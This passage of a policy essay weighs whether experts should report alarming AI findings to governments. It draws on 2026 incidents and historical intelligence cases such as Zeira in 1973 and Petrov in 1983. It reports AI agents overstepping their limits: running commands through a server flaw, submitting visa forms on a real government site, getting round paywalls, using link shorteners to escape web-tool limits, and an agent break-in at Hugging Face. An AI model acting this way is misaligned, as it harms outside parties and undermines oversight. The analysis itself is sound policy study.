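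Whether this was an overreaction depends on what the order prevented. If Anthropic was right, it prevented almost nothing, because an attacker could have used another company's model the same evening. The disruption was large, since Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and some of them used it to secure software. If Sacks was right, the order kept a cyberweapon out of the wrong hands for 18 days. The published evidence favours Anthropic's account. But Sacks had said that a patch would end the order, so the fact that the controls were lifted is also consistent with his.

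The order's scope is harder to defend than the decision to act, because the concern was a single way around one model's safeguards and the order covered every foreign national's use of two models. A short deadline for a fix would have been less disruptive, although Sacks would say that officials had already asked for a fix and been refused.

Ben Murphy, a scholar at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might keep more models to themselves and talk less to the government about possible vulnerabilities. Anthropic had given officials early access to Mythos and warned them about its hacking abilities, and Murphy thought this openness had backfired. Murphy conceded that officials might have reached the same conclusion without the warnings. Still, Sacks used Anthropic's own warnings to argue that the flaw was serious, which is the strongest evidence from 2026 in support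 of experts who fear speaking plainly.

Officials may also simply have been hostile to Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of Claude in domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to the Brennan Center. A federal court in California later found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation in September, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Sacks denied any link between those disputes and the export order.

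OpenAI's experience in the same month gives that denial some support. It briefed the government before releasing GPT-5.6 and, at the government's request, limited the first release to partners officials had approved, according to reports the OECD collected. Officials were evidently nervous about any model with strong hacking abilities, whoever made it. But OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order on a Friday evening, when customers were already using its product. The difference may be due to the earlier quarrel, or just to Fable already being public.

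### Anthropic's October disclosures

In October Anthropic reported on itself. Its models had taken actions on real websites that nobody had intended, during tests and the company's internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, sorts the actions into four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
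- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction on data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to escape the limits of a web tool

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said that it had briefed the White House and notified each agency involved, and that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

In the best-known case, a model submitted visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic told the department about them on 8 October. A State Department official said that the department had processed none of the applications and that the model had not compromised any agency systems, as Aydogan (2026) reported in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

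In July, Philadelphia police received a false tip from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, through a website about unsolved murders. The department's system marked the tip as spam, and the police called the delay in telling them "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Anthropic's public report left out the names of the organisations and some details of each case. The company said the organisations had asked for this and that it wanted to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Officials already had the names from the briefings, so this was not a case of withholding findings from governments. The public learned about the visa forms from the State Department instead.

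The White House responded on the day Anthropic published. President Trump had just named the leaders of a new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials assigned to decide how the government should handle advanced AI. In its first action, the force announced that every AI company must disclose incidents involving its models and repair the harm, and called this a national security obligation companies could not decline. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described the action as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

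The force's leaders also warned the whole industry that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Nobody reported any penalty for Anthropic. The company itself chose to suspend live internet access in all its internal evaluations, which probably slows its testing.

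The demand was out of proportion to the event. Twenty incomplete visa forms prompted a demand on the whole industry, though Anthropic considered the event much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported on 30 July and 9 September. When the White House first responded publicly to the Hugging Face break-in, it said that it was monitoring the matter. In early September, seven weeks after OpenAI acknowledged the break-in, the administration's new AI framework still had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by unreleased models, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The White House was also keeping the framework secret, and the companies it had consulted were working largely from memory.

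Timing explains some of this. The force did not exist in July, and public alarm about the earlier break-ins helped create it. By October it needed a first case, and Anthropic supplied one that affected a federal government website. Companies cannot count on officials to react in proportion to the harm, because the reaction also depends on who was affected and what else officials are trying to do at the time.

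### What the reporting demand requires now

The force called reporting mandatory, but it has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Its announcement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the force discussed no new laws or rules, but it adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the council of science advisers that Sacks co-chaired in June. The report will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*.

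Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and vice chair of Trump's AI task force, is building a reporting system meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reports that at the 12 November meeting he described progress on national standards for developers' incident reports, but that the work was not finished. The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October define the events well, but Hoefer notes that they are voluntary. A company with a finding in early December therefore knew that the White House expected a report, but it had no published federal deadline to meet and no stated penalty for missing one.

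The government can still act without an incident-reporting law, as it did in June when it shut down two models for most of a month. A company that ignored the demand wouldn't know whether officials would use export controls again or impose a procurement ban. The penalty is hard to predict whether a company withholds its findings or reports them. A company's report would go to a group led by the director of national intelligence, a Pentagon official, and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices.

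Officials have changed their minds about how much protection to offer in return for reports. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the government would not shield AI companies from liability (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). The warning about delay followed in October. By November, the force was discussing how to encourage reports by easing the legal consequences.

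Accounts of that November discussion differ on who would benefit. Reuters wrote that the force wanted providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to come forward about attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software vendor's news page, describes the force as urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents. It is safer to rely on Reuters. The vendor's post also includes a detail that is telling if accurate, which is that officials conceded that existing standards for regulatory action might discourage sharing.

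A memo dated 7 December is closer to the Reuters version. In it, the administration asks federal agencies to spend 12 months encouraging companies to report cyber threats voluntarily, and to propose ways of reducing the liability that reporting can create. Companies would still have to fix the vulnerabilities they report. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim as getting more information about threats to companies, including incidents they have no legal duty to disclose.

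On that description, Hugging Face would have qualified for protection in July because it was the victim of an intrusion. It is much less clear whether OpenAI would have qualified, because a policy written for victims may not cover the company whose model did the damage. Frontier developers with alarming findings will usually be in OpenAI's position. The memo also only starts a review, and an agency's promise not to act on a report might not bind a state attorney general or a private plaintiff.

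### After Hugging Face: the EU inquiry and California's lawsuit

According to Fischer and Presta, the European AI Office's inquiry concerns what OpenAI disclosed in its voluntary report, not its decision to report. Even so, a company that volunteers a thin report can face more questions than one that sends nothing.

The office had good reason to ask for more, since OpenAI's public account of the break-in changed and grew between July and August. An inquiry is also one of the few ways an official can go beyond the company's own account. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent external investigation after an incident. GovAI regards this as a serious gap, and the narrow voluntary investigations after the break-in did not fill it.

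Australia, where OpenAI's agents had got into a government website, also demanded answers, and its complaint was mainly about when and how it heard.

California took longer to act but went further. According to GovAI, state officials said in September that the break-in had not met the threshold for mandatory reporting under SB 53. But on 16 November, almost four months after OpenAI told the public about the break-in, the state sued the company. It alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

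Under these two positions, a company can face a lawsuit over an event it had no duty to report. SB 53 specifies which events a developer must report to the state, but a state can hold a company responsible for careless testing whether or not that law required a report. A company therefore gains little protection from concluding, even correctly, that an event falls outside the reporting law.

The suit has some political support. A week after California filed, *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) argued that states have an opportunity and a moral duty to protect their citizens' safety unless Congress acts on AI. California's is the only state suit over the incident so far. It concerns an actual intrusion into another company's systems, and it is hard to call it excessive before a court has examined the safeguards. Companies might still argue that fifty states suing over the same incident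 would be an overreaction, even if each suit were reasonable.

The word "foreseeable" is troubling for anyone deciding how much to disclose, because a plaintiff could use a company's own report to argue that it should have seen an attack coming. OpenAI's August report, for example, gives the dates of warnings that the company missed in May and June. California may have had other evidence, and a court could have ordered OpenAI to produce its records anyway. Even so, a lawyer at another company might now advise leaving such dates out of a voluntary report.

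### Punishing the report, the conduct or the delay

The table sets the responses side by side.

| Finding | Who told officials | What officials did | How soon | Known cost to the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Way round Fable 5's safeguards (June) | Amazon, according to Semafor's source | Barred foreign nationals from two models | Within a week of Fable's release | Fable offline for about 18 days |
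| Visa applications (May and August) | Anthropic | Declared reporting mandatory for all AI companies | One day after Anthropic told the State Department | Public criticism |
| False police tip (July) | Anthropic | Police complained publicly about the delay | Within days | Public criticism |
| Hugging Face break-in (July), EU | OpenAI | Opened an inquiry into the disclosure | By the end of November | Answering the inquiry, with a fine possible |
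| Hugging Face break-in (July), California | OpenAI, by announcing it | Sued over safeguards | Almost four months | Defending the lawsuit |

Officials did not openly punish a company for reporting in any of these cases. The June order followed a report by Amazon, and according to Sacks, officials imposed it because Anthropic refused to act. California's complaint concerns the safeguards. The AI Office objected to the content of a report, and the Philadelphia police objected to receiving a report late.

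Officials who object to delay have not distinguished carefully enough between late detection and late reporting. The Philadelphia delay was mostly slow detection. If the White House measures "delayed notification" from the event, a company that detects a problem late and reports it at once is treated the same as one that hid it. This encourages companies to improve their monitoring, but it also gives an engineer who finds an old incident in the logs a reason not to report it, because even an immediate report would already be late. Measuring from discovery would avoid this problem, provided officials could check when the company discovered the incident.

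A company usually controls the evidence of its own conduct, and reporting hands that evidence to officials. Even if officials punish only conduct, a lawsuit that a report makes possible looks to the company much like a penalty for reporting. Officials can promise not to penalise the act of reporting and lose nothing by it, but if they promised not to penalise anything a report reveals, a careless company could gain immunity by confessing. Bessent's refusal to act as a shield and the December memo fall on different sides of this problem, and the administration has not yet said where it will draw the line.

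A company that withholds an incident risks having someone else reveal it. Reuters reported that OpenAI and other companies disclosed further breakouts weeks or months after they happened, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. According to GovAI, breached companies and government evaluators have also brought incidents to light. Hugging Face had gone to the police and the public before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Once an agent has accessed somebody else's system, the company that runs it can no longer decide alone whether officials find out. Companies can much more easily withhold a finding from inside a sandbox, where there is no outside victim.

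The cases therefore support a narrower fear than the one experts usually express. No company in this group reported its own incident and then lost its product. However, the June case shows that officials can act on a disputed finding within days, far more broadly than the finding seems to justify, and without ever publishing their reasons. This does not appear to be the normal response, since a far more serious event in July led at first to little action.

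Three episodes in six months are too few to estimate a probability, especially since all involved the same two AI companies and mostly the same administration. They also weren't randomly selected. When a company privately tells an official about a problem and the official responds sensibly, the exchange usually doesn't make the news, so the public cases probably make officials look worse than they are. But the public record could also make officials look better than they are, because a company that came under quiet pressure after a report might keep that to itself to avoid angering the government further.

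No individual researcher in these cases took a finding to the government alone, either. Amazon's researchers wrote a paper, and the company's chief executive dealt with the White House. It is not known whether the researchers expected an export ban, or would have written the paper differently if they had. Moussouris read their work as help for defenders, but officials treated it as proof of a dangerous flaw.

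## Warnings withheld from leaders: Israel in 1973 and the Soviet Union in 1983

In the 2026 cases, officials found out about the danger and people argued over their response. Cases where an expert kept leaders uninformed are harder to study, because the documents usually stay secret for decades. Israel, however, has released dozens of testimonies about the intelligence failure before the Yom Kippur War of 1973. The head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, had let ministers believe that secret listening devices were working while they were switched off. The Soviet case is often told as the opposite story. In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, correctly told his superiors that an alarm of an American missile attack was false.

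### The listening devices in Egypt

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. About 80% of Israel's army were reservists who had to be called up, so the country's defence depended on at least two days' warning. According to Brookings' *Enigma*, military intelligence had promised in writing in 1972 that five or six days' warning was much more likely. The leaders got a few hours' warning. On the Golan Heights, 177 Israeli tanks faced 1,400 Syrian ones, and more than 2,600 Israelis died in the war.

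The leaders' confidence rested partly on devices that Israeli commandos had probably planted on the Egyptian side of the Suez Canal. Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* cites an American author who described them as battery-powered bugs on buried telephone and cable lines and said they could also pick up conversations in the rooms where the telephones stood. Officials called the devices the "special means of collection", and the few leaders who knew about them saw them as an insurance policy.

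In May 1973 the policy seemed to work. Egypt massed troops, and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, prepared for war. Zeira said there would be none. The devices indicated an exercise, and the Egyptians stood down. Zeira's reputation soared, although he had been right for the wrong reasons. QOSHE's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira’s successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025) explains that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had planned to attack in May but postponed because Syria asked for more time.

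That summer the Egyptians found some related Israeli equipment. Israel feared they would find the rest, so it limited the devices to a test of a few hours every few weeks. Only Zeira could order further use. The table draws mainly on testimony to the Agranat Commission, the official inquiry into the war.

| Date (1973) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 25 September | King Hussein of Jordan secretly warns the prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syria is ready for war and that Egypt will probably join in |
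| 30 September to 4 October | Menachem Digli, head of intelligence collection, asks Zeira two or three times a day to switch the devices on, and Zeira refuses |
| 1 October | Egypt begins a large exercise that hides its preparations |
| 1 to 6 October | Elazar twice asks Zeira whether all sources are in use and, by Elazar's later account, hears that they are |
| Night of 4 October | Soviet advisers' families leave Egypt and Syria; Zeira allows the devices to run for some hours |
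| 5 October, morning | Dayan asks whether there is anything unusual on the Egyptian lines, and Zeira answers "Totally quiet" |
| 5 October, midnight | The devices come fully into use |
| 6 October, about 4:30 am | Zeira reports that war will start at 6 pm |
| 6 October, 2 pm | Egypt and Syria attack |

Zeira told the commission that he would switch the devices on only when he was uncertain, and that for most of that week he had no doubt he was watching an exercise. When the commissioners asked why he had not consulted Elazar, he said that he did not usually pass the buck upward, according to Israel Hayom's *IDF 'special devices' in Egypt turned off before 1973 war, documents show*. One commissioner, Yitzhak Nebenzahl, retorted that this was "a matter of life and death". Dayan testified that he had been certain the devices were on, and that this was largely why he believed Egypt could not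 surprise Israel. Meir did not know they were off either, according to Ynetnews' *Golda Meir protocols from Agranat Commission released*.

It is far from certain that the devices would have revealed the attack in advance. Noam Shapira, who was responsible for signals intelligence on the Egyptian front, thought they would have added nothing to the warnings Israel already had. The historian Yigal Kipnis points out that the Egyptians sent the order to attack by hand, in paper envelopes. Uri Naaman, then a young intelligence officer, remembered that the devices confirmed real preparations for war once they were switched on, but Zeira said the devices gave no sign of war until it began.

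The false belief that the devices were on did harm regardless of what they could have detected. Suppose a hypothetical minister thought war was 30% likely and believed the devices would catch preparations four times in five and never raise a false alarm. Silence from working devices should lower that estimate to about 8%, but silence from devices that are off should leave it at 30%. The leaders made the same mistake when they took a lack of evidence as reassurance. An official can make it too if an AI company reports that its monitoring found nothing and nobody mentions that the monitoring covered only one test in ten.

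### Did Zeira mislead his superiors on purpose?

Uri Bar-Joseph, an Israeli political scientist, has made the fullest case that Zeira knew leaders wrongly believed the devices were running and chose not to correct them. Bar-Joseph's *The “Special Means of Collection”* (2013) argues that this misunderstanding explains why Israel decided not to mobilise despite its wealth of intelligence. Leaders who believe a device is running ask what it has picked up, not whether it is on. Bar-Joseph told Israel Hayom that Zeira's silence "was calculated."

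Zeira, who died in November 2025 at 97, disputed this. He said he had a document from the operator showing that the devices ran for more than nine hours, until 11 am on Friday 5 October, and picked up nothing of value. Yossi Langotsky, who commanded the unit that ran them, said this was only a technical check, due to finish by 6 am. Kipnis sided with Zeira because he had seen a telegram listing the lines the operator had monitored.

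If Zeira and Kipnis are right, "Totally quiet" was literally true when Dayan heard it. But that doesn't excuse what Zeira told Elazar earlier in the week, when both sides agree the devices were off. The evidence for those conversations is weaker than it looks, because it comes from Elazar, who was defending his reputation, and Digli and another officer, Yoel Ben-Porat, later repeated his account. Still, Elazar testified that he learned only after the war that the devices had been off, and Dayan and the minister Israel Galili were just as surprised. It is hard to see how so many leaders could hold the same false belief for a week without their intelligence chief noticing.

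Zeira's motive is less clear. Bar-Joseph called it a mystery that would probably never be fully solved, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Why did Israel fail to anticipate the Yom Kippur War?* (2014). Fear of losing the devices explains why he kept them off, but not why he hid that they were off from two men who already knew they existed.

Fear of overreaction could explain why Zeira kept quiet. When Ben-Porat, who commanded the signals intelligence unit, asked to call up 100 to 150 reservists, Zeira refused. Ben-Porat testified that Zeira told him intelligence was supposed to "calm the nerves of the country", not destabilise society and the market, according to Bob's *Declassified Yom Kippur War papers reveal new insights into '73 intel units*. Zeira also argued that the economy could not bear a mobilisation every time Arab armies massed, according to The Washington Free Beacon's *Israel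 Failed to Activate Top Secret System Ahead of Yom Kippur War*. Leaders who learned that the secret intelligence system they relied on was switched off might well have mobilised, and Zeira was sure that this would be a waste. Nobody has produced a statement from Zeira giving this as his reason, so it remains an inference.

The worry was reasonable. Dayan told the inquiry he had warned Elazar that a call-up meant going to war, and that others could use it to accuse Israel of aggression. But weighing those risks was the job of Elazar, Dayan and Meir, and they did it while misinformed about what their intelligence service was doing.

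Zeira hid how little he had done to check for a danger he did not believe in. A second episode comes closer to withholding a finding. At 4:45 pm on 5 October, his service received a report that the Syrians attributed the Soviet departures to a coming war. Meir and Elazar did not see it until 6:35 the next morning. Ahronheim's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission* quotes a letter in which Zeira's deputy, Arye Shalev, says Zeira ordered the delay. Shalev was under investigation himself and had reason to shift the blame. Zeira said he did not remember giving the order, but he also wrote that the service "may have hoped to receive more significant news soon".

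Zvi Zamir, head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, also waited for more complete information. According to Israel National News, he testified that important information did not reach Meir because "we didn’t want to give the Prime Minister an incomplete report". An incomplete report on 4 October would have been more useful to her than the complete one on the morning of the war.

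Israeli historian Adam Raz accepts that Zeira misled Elazar but disputes Bar-Joseph's view that he also misled Dayan. In *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, Raz argues that Dayan knew the devices were off. He believes Dayan wanted Egypt and Syria to attack first and Israel to stop them on a new defensive line, which would settle the borders without a negotiated return of occupied land. That plan did not require knowing the hour of the attack. In Raz's account, Zeira served Dayan's policy by keeping the information from Meir and Elazar, who wanted to use a war to defeat Egypt's army and then bargain for peace.

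Raz's theory gives Zeira a motive, which Bar-Joseph's account lacks. But it requires Dayan to have lied to the commission, and to have asked Zeira about the Egyptian lines in front of Elazar knowing that the answer would mislead Elazar. It also doesn't fit easily with the evidence that Zeira did not expect a war. Bar-Joseph's account is more likely because it requires fewer people to have been pretending.

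Either way, an intelligence officer influenced policy by controlling what leaders knew. Bar-Joseph had already studied that problem in *Intelligence Intervention in the Politics of Democratic States* (1995), which covers four affairs in Britain, Israel and the United States. They include the Zinoviev letter of 1924, a forgery that damaged Britain's Labour government when the press published it days before an election, and the CIA's conduct before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Bar-Joseph argues that professional ethics should guide intelligence work, but that political pressure and bureaucratic or personal interests often influence it. Officers can also intervene by altering an estimate, but withholding is harder to catch because leaders have no text to question.

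The Agranat Commission (1974) judged Zeira less harshly than Bar-Joseph does. In its interim report, it blamed him and Shalev above all for clinging to "the conception", the belief that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. It found no grounds for Zeira's promise that he could always give enough warning. It referred to the devices only indirectly, saying he had shown "exaggerated caution" by not using additional measures available to him. It described his testimony as very frank and recommended his removal for bad judgement, not for deceit.

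The commission also recommended removing Elazar, who said he was one of those misled. It cleared Dayan, reasoning that he was not obliged to order more precautions than his generals advised. Elazar complained to the cabinet that the commission had judged the two of them by different criteria, according to Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir’s Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974*.

### What Petrov saw, and what he reported

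Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm sounded and a panel displayed a warning that the United States had launched a missile. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating, and within minutes it reported four more launches. Missiles from American soil would have taken about half an hour to arrive. Relations between the two countries were very bad, since Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard less than four weeks earlier.

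Petrov told his superiors by telephone that it was a false alarm. He later explained why, most fully to David Hoffman of the Washington Post in 1999. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The operators watching the satellite's optical images could not see a rocket's flame. Ground radars showed nothing, though this was weak evidence at first because missiles that far away would still have been below their horizon. He also distrusted the system. He was an engineer who had helped write its operating instructions, and he knew the military had rushed it into service the year before with known faults.

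His reasons were good but not conclusive. Soviet planners feared a small first strike meant to kill the leadership before the main attack, and five missiles would have been consistent with one. Petrov said in later interviews that he had put the chances of a real attack at about even, but he gave his superiors a firm judgement and left out his doubt, which is a kind of softening. Investigators eventually traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an angle the satellite's designers had not allowed for. His superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him for not keeping his log up to date during the alarm.

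Petrov, whom popular accounts credit with single-handedly preventing a nuclear war, had no authority to launch anything. The commanders of the warning system, the General Staff and the political leadership were all above him. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that nobody could even have considered using nuclear weapons based on data from a single system before radars and other sources had confirmed it. Russia had an interest in saying so, and Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, was much less confident that frightened leaders with a few minutes to decide would have waited for confirmation.

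The mission's account of the procedure is probably more accurate, but Blair's worry is that people might not have followed it. If Petrov had reported the alarm as a real attack, the radars would have shown some minutes later that he was wrong. In the meantime, Soviet forces might have gone on higher alert, and the Americans might have noticed and done the same. Petrov's judgement removed a serious danger, but other safeguards remained between the alarm and a launch.

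### The NORAD alarm of November 1979

Four years earlier, Americans had faced a more frightening display and reported it to their superiors. On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command centre, its backup site in Maryland and the headquarters of the bomber and missile forces.

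The staff on duty shared the alarm. Officers called a conference to assess the threat, missile crews received a warning, and fighters took off. The president's emergency command aircraft also took off, without the president aboard. Meanwhile, NORAD's staff checked the raw data from the satellites and radars, bypassing the computer that had produced the alarm. None of the sensors had detected a launch, and within about six minutes the officers had concluded that the alarm was false. Somebody had fed data from a training exercise into the live warning system.

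Within days, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter about the danger of such errors, and the take-offs could have alarmed Moscow had the confusion lasted longer. But the officers could reasonably share a frightening report because they could quickly check it against evidence that did not come from the same computer.

People often link this alarm to a well-known story about Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. An aide woke him at three in the morning with news of an attack, then called again to say that 2,200 missiles were on their way. Brzezinski held off calling the president while he waited for confirmation, and a third call cancelled the alarm. The time of the first call fits a false alarm in June 1980 better than this one. Brzezinski also withheld a warning, but only for minutes. He knew what evidence he was waiting for and meant to call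 Carter before the time for a decision ran out, whereas Zeira had set no such limit on his wait for "more significant news".

### Why the outcomes differed

Petrov and Zeira both trusted their own judgement over an alarming signal. Petrov was confident because he knew how the instrument worked and where it might fail, and he had several separate reasons to doubt it. Zeira had a theory about Sadat's intentions, which he used both to explain away the warnings and to decide that he needn't collect more intelligence. He had real expertise, but he didn't test his judgement in the way his own staff were asking him to.

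Zeira also had more time than Petrov, who had to report within minutes, before any further evidence could reach him. Zeira had a week, with a collection chief in his office several times a day, and could have told Elazar in one sentence that the devices were off and why.

In 1979 and 1983, radars also provided information that did not depend on the person giving the judgement, but Israel had no equivalent. The Agranat Commission found that military intelligence was the only body evaluating intelligence, so the chief of staff, the ministers and the prime minister all received the same view. Dissent was unwelcome inside the service. Shalev dismissed as an alarmist an analyst who took King Hussein's warning seriously, and Aviezer Yaari, an officer who warned of war days before it began, was reprimanded, according to Ynetnews' *Aviezer Yaari, IDF general rebuked over Yom Kippur War warning*.

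Most officials who deal with AI companies, like Israel's leaders in 1973, have no independent source of warning, so an expert's silence is more dangerous for them than it was in Petrov's case in 1983.

Luck also played a part in both cases. Petrov's best argument that the alarm was false was the small number of missiles, only five. In 1979, NORAD's screens had falsely shown a full-scale attack, and by the same reasoning he would have concluded that it was real. The satellite fault happened to produce a small number on a night when a sceptical engineer was on duty. Israel had been unlucky in May 1973, when Sadat postponed his attack, which made Zeira's calm seem reliable.

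### The silences that leave no record

These cases are poor evidence on how often withholding goes wrong. In Jervis, Dahl and colleagues' *Roundtable 10-15* (2018), Robert Jervis, a leading scholar of intelligence failure, admitted that almost all studies of the subject, including his own, looked only at failures without comparing them with successes. The roundtable discusses a book by Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott that tries to correct this by pairing failures with later cases from the same wars. In one of the book's successes, on 12 October 1973, Mossad officers bypassed normal channels to get a warning of a new Egyptian offensive to their chief, who was in a meeting with Meir. The warning gave Israel time to prepare and changed the course of the war.

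Pairing helps with warnings that reached leaders, but not with those that experts withheld. If Egypt's October exercise had been only an exercise, there would have been no commission. The devices would have stayed off, Elazar would have gone on believing they were on, and colleagues would have praised Zeira's nerve a second time. Analysts may have withheld many warnings that would have proved false, saving their governments a great deal of trouble. Nobody has counted these cases, so a list of known ones makes withholding look more disastrous than it is.

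The record also misleads in the other direction, by making withholding look safer than it is. The public heard about Petrov because he was right, and even then only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. An officer who wrongly dismissed a real attack might have left nobody to write the history. Near misses are also missing from the record, since a leader who never learns of a warning has no reason to ask for it. These cases cannot establish how often withholding causes harm, but they do show how it can. Withholding caused harm in Israel even though its leaders had plenty of other warnings.

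Even after a catastrophe, it can remain unclear whether a warning was withheld. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, has claimed that Ronen Bar, then head of the internal security service, Shin Bet, withheld critical information in the hours before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Bar accepted responsibility for the intelligence failure but also blamed Netanyahu's policies. *Populists vs. Spies in Israel and Beyond* (Riemer, Wajner and Eiran, 2025) argues that populist leaders gain from blaming their spies after a disaster, and notes that the government had refused to set up a national commission of inquiry. According to *Netanyahu vs. Ronen Bar* (Amoday, 2026), Bar says the published excerpts from the records leave out his warnings, and the full transcripts remain unpublished. In October 2026 Bar sued Netanyahu, disputing that Shin Bet had concealed intelligence that night and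 seeking the release of classified records (Eichner, 2026, *Former Shin Bet chief Ronen Bar sues Netanyahu over Oct. 7 accusations*). Until those records are public, outsiders can't tell whether Bar withheld information or Netanyahu is trying to shift the blame.

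## Deciding whether to tell the government

Petrov and Zeira are easy to judge now because we know that no missiles were coming in Petrov's case and that Egypt did attack in Zeira's. An expert with an alarming finding about an AI system has to decide whether to report it while both the danger and the official response are uncertain. If the expert says nothing, officials may be unable to prevent a disaster, but if they are told, they may cause one by how they respond.

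### The case for withholding

The most serious reason to withhold a finding is that officials may act on it in ways nobody can undo. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium atoms released more neutrons than it used up, so a chain reaction could cause an enormous explosion. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) reports that he first vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. By then he thought he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

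Albert Einstein later regretted the letter that he and the physicist Leo Szilárd wrote to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI race*, quotes Einstein as saying that he would have "done nothing" if he had known Germany would fail to build one. Staying silent might not have changed much, since other physicists were doing similar experiments. But Einstein and Szilárd raised the alarm in good faith and then had almost no say in how governments responded.

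News of a dangerous AI system could start a race in the same way. An official who reads that a model can break into almost any network learns that it is both dangerous and powerful. Its power is easier to grasp, and an official who grasps only that may want the country to have such a model before its rivals do.

Some influential people in AI are wary of governments more generally. Holden Karnofsky wrote in Cold Takes' *How major governments can help with the most important century* (2023) that he was "honestly nervous about most possible ways that governments could get involved", because so little was known about the situations they would face. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, warns in *The Adolescence of Technology* that regulations commonly backfire, especially when the technology is changing fast. Both men also expect governments to play a necessary part, and being wary of regulation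 does not imply wanting to hide findings from regulators.

The Fable 5 order pushed some people closer to that conclusion. Two weeks into the shutdown, Arel (2026), in *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls*, suggested with low confidence, as Ben Murphy had before, that Anthropic's openness might have counted against it. Arel also raised a worry that doesn't depend on the government's motive. If the most careful developer has a lead of only a few months and plans to devote it to safety work, a badly aimed order could use it up.

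Other critics said that Anthropic should have lied about its models' abilities or kept quiet, according to *American government takes down Claude Fable*, a LessWrong post that rejects this view. One reader pointed out that companies might also test their models less so that they have nothing to report.

The case for withholding a finding is strongest when the evidence for it is weak. If an agent does something alarming once in a thousand runs, the cause may be a mistake in the test. If the report is a false alarm, an official who acts on it may do harm with no benefit, and one who learns of the error may ignore the next report.

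### The case for telling

The main argument for telling the government is that the decision belongs to someone other than the experts. William Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years on controlling AI systems smarter than people, argues that anyone making a decision that could lead to disaster should seek authority that is as broad and legitimate as circumstances allow. The Manhattan Project was kept secret from most of Congress. Saunders accepts that secrecy is sometimes justified, but he would set "an extremely high bar" for leaving out the legislature.

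He gives two reasons for not trusting insiders to decide alone. Some of them have a lot of money or power at stake. Others have spent so long building a system and making it safe that they find it hard to think critically about how it might still go wrong. This group includes many of the researchers who make alarming findings.

The most common excuse for secrecy is that the information might reach an enemy. Saunders wants anyone who gives this excuse to specify, based on current intelligence, who would get the information and what they would do with it. Experts can also ask officials about hypothetical cases before there is any finding to withhold. For example, a company could ask an agency how it would respond if an AI agent escaped from a test, and learn something about the risk of overreaction.

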